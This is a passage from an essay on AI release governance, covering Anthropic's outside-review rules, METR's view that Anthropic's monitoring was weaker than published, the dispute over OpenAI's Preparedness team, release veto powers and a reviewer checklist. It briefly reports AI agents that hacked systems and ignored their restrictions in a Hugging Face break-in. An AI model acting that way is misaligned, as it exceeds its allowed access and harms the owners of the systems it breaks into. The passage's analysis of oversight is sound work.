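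The argument that a model is too limited to be dangerous stops supporting release as models improve. Anthropic's policy allows this argument while the danger is merely plausible, but later calls for evidence about safeguards and behaviour. METR's review suggests that this evidence was not ready. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied. Readers of the public version could not have discovered this, which is a strong reason to let outsiders read the full version.

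Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a report covers models that meet its threshold for automated AI research and omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. But it also lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request a review at any time and approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their criticisms as long as they don't disclose confidential details.

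#### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. The team's job was to assess catastrophic risks and design ways to contain them. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and added a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

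Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now have responsibility for separate risk areas. They mainly dispute whether to call that disbanding the team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team for about five months, moved to work on AI that improves itself.

TNW gives the argument for each structure. Specialists who sit with the engineers can act on what they find, whereas warnings sent to a central team may go no further. Under the old structure, though, one named team could see all the risks together and answer for its advice. The new structure seems likely to handle the details of each risk better, but to do worse on risks that span more than one area, such as the Hugging Face break-in, which involved both hacking ability and agents that ignored their restrictions.

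TNW suggested judging the outcome by whether OpenAI announces its next pause or someone else discovers it. OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra itself, which counts in its favour. But in its November account, OpenAI wrote only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions. Under the 2025 framework, that group had to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient whenever a model reached High. If the review has become optional, OpenAI should say when it applies.

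### Who may stop a release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can advise against a launch but cannot stop one, because the company's leadership can reject its recommendations. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more power than an adviser, since the officer approves releases together with the chief executive, but the policy does not specify what happens if they disagree. At both companies, people responsible for the business make or share the final decision.

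Developers are under pressure to avoid delays, which cost money at once, in amounts that anyone can count, while the harm they prevent might never have happened. TNW connects OpenAI's reorganisation to an expected stock market listing and to Sam Altman's instruction that staff concentrate on the core ChatGPT business. Nobody has shown that the expected listing or the instruction affected a safety decision. There is also evidence that OpenAI will accept delays for safety. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, as saying that staff could not proceed with training runs until these met the new requirements, however long that took.

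Some rules make it easier to resist pressure to release. The burden of proof should be on the people who want to release, so that missing evidence leads to a hold. Several named people should each be able to stop a launch, and restarting it should require more than one of them. Anyone who overrules a safety recommendation should have to explain why in writing, and the board should see the explanation before the launch. It also helps to set the release date after the safety review, because once the company has given customers a date, every open question looks like an obstacle.

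Ordinary employees are another check. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously, and promises to protect them from retaliation and to give the board quarterly updates. It shares the full text of its risk reports with at least 200 employees. Until July, all staff with regular clearance received the full text, but they now receive a version with some omissions. OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendations. These measures work only if employees can see enough to notice a problem, so Anthropic's narrower sharing weakens this check, although protecting very sensitive information is a sensible reason for it.

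### A checklist for reviewers

Anyone reviewing a release afterwards should ask for documents with their creation dates, since a company can write a convincing risk assessment after deciding to release. They should also ask for the file on a launch that the company delayed, restricted or refused. If there is no such launch, either the products have all been very safe or the process can't stop a launch.

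| Stage | Records that exist if the process worked | Signs that it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the limit | A dated limit, or a list of results that would block release, older than the first test results | The limit first appears beside the results, or changed shortly before the decision |
| Ranking | A list of risks with ranges, reasons and disagreements | Every risk rated low, or a list copied from the previous model |
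| Evidence | Entries from threat models, red teams, users, incidents and outside research | No complaints, no near misses and no finding from outside the company |
| Choosing safeguards | The scenario and step that each safeguard addresses | Safeguards that match no scenario, or severe scenarios with no safeguard |
| Testing safeguards | Results for the released version, with all safeguards running together and the number of attempts | Success rates without counts, or tests of an earlier version |
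| Residual risk | An estimate compared with the limit, and the assumptions that would overturn it | Comparisons only with the previous model or with competitors |
| Advice | Written recommendations, including objections | Unanimous approval every time, with doubts only in chat messages |
| Decision | The name of the person who decided, the options considered and the reasons for overruling anyone | A launch date older than the review, or nobody who can say who decided |
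| Conditions | Events that would lead to a restriction or withdrawal, and the people who may act on them | Nobody has ever practised switching the product off |
| After release | A comparison of predicted and actual failures, followed by changes to the threat model | The last edit to the risk file dates from launch day |
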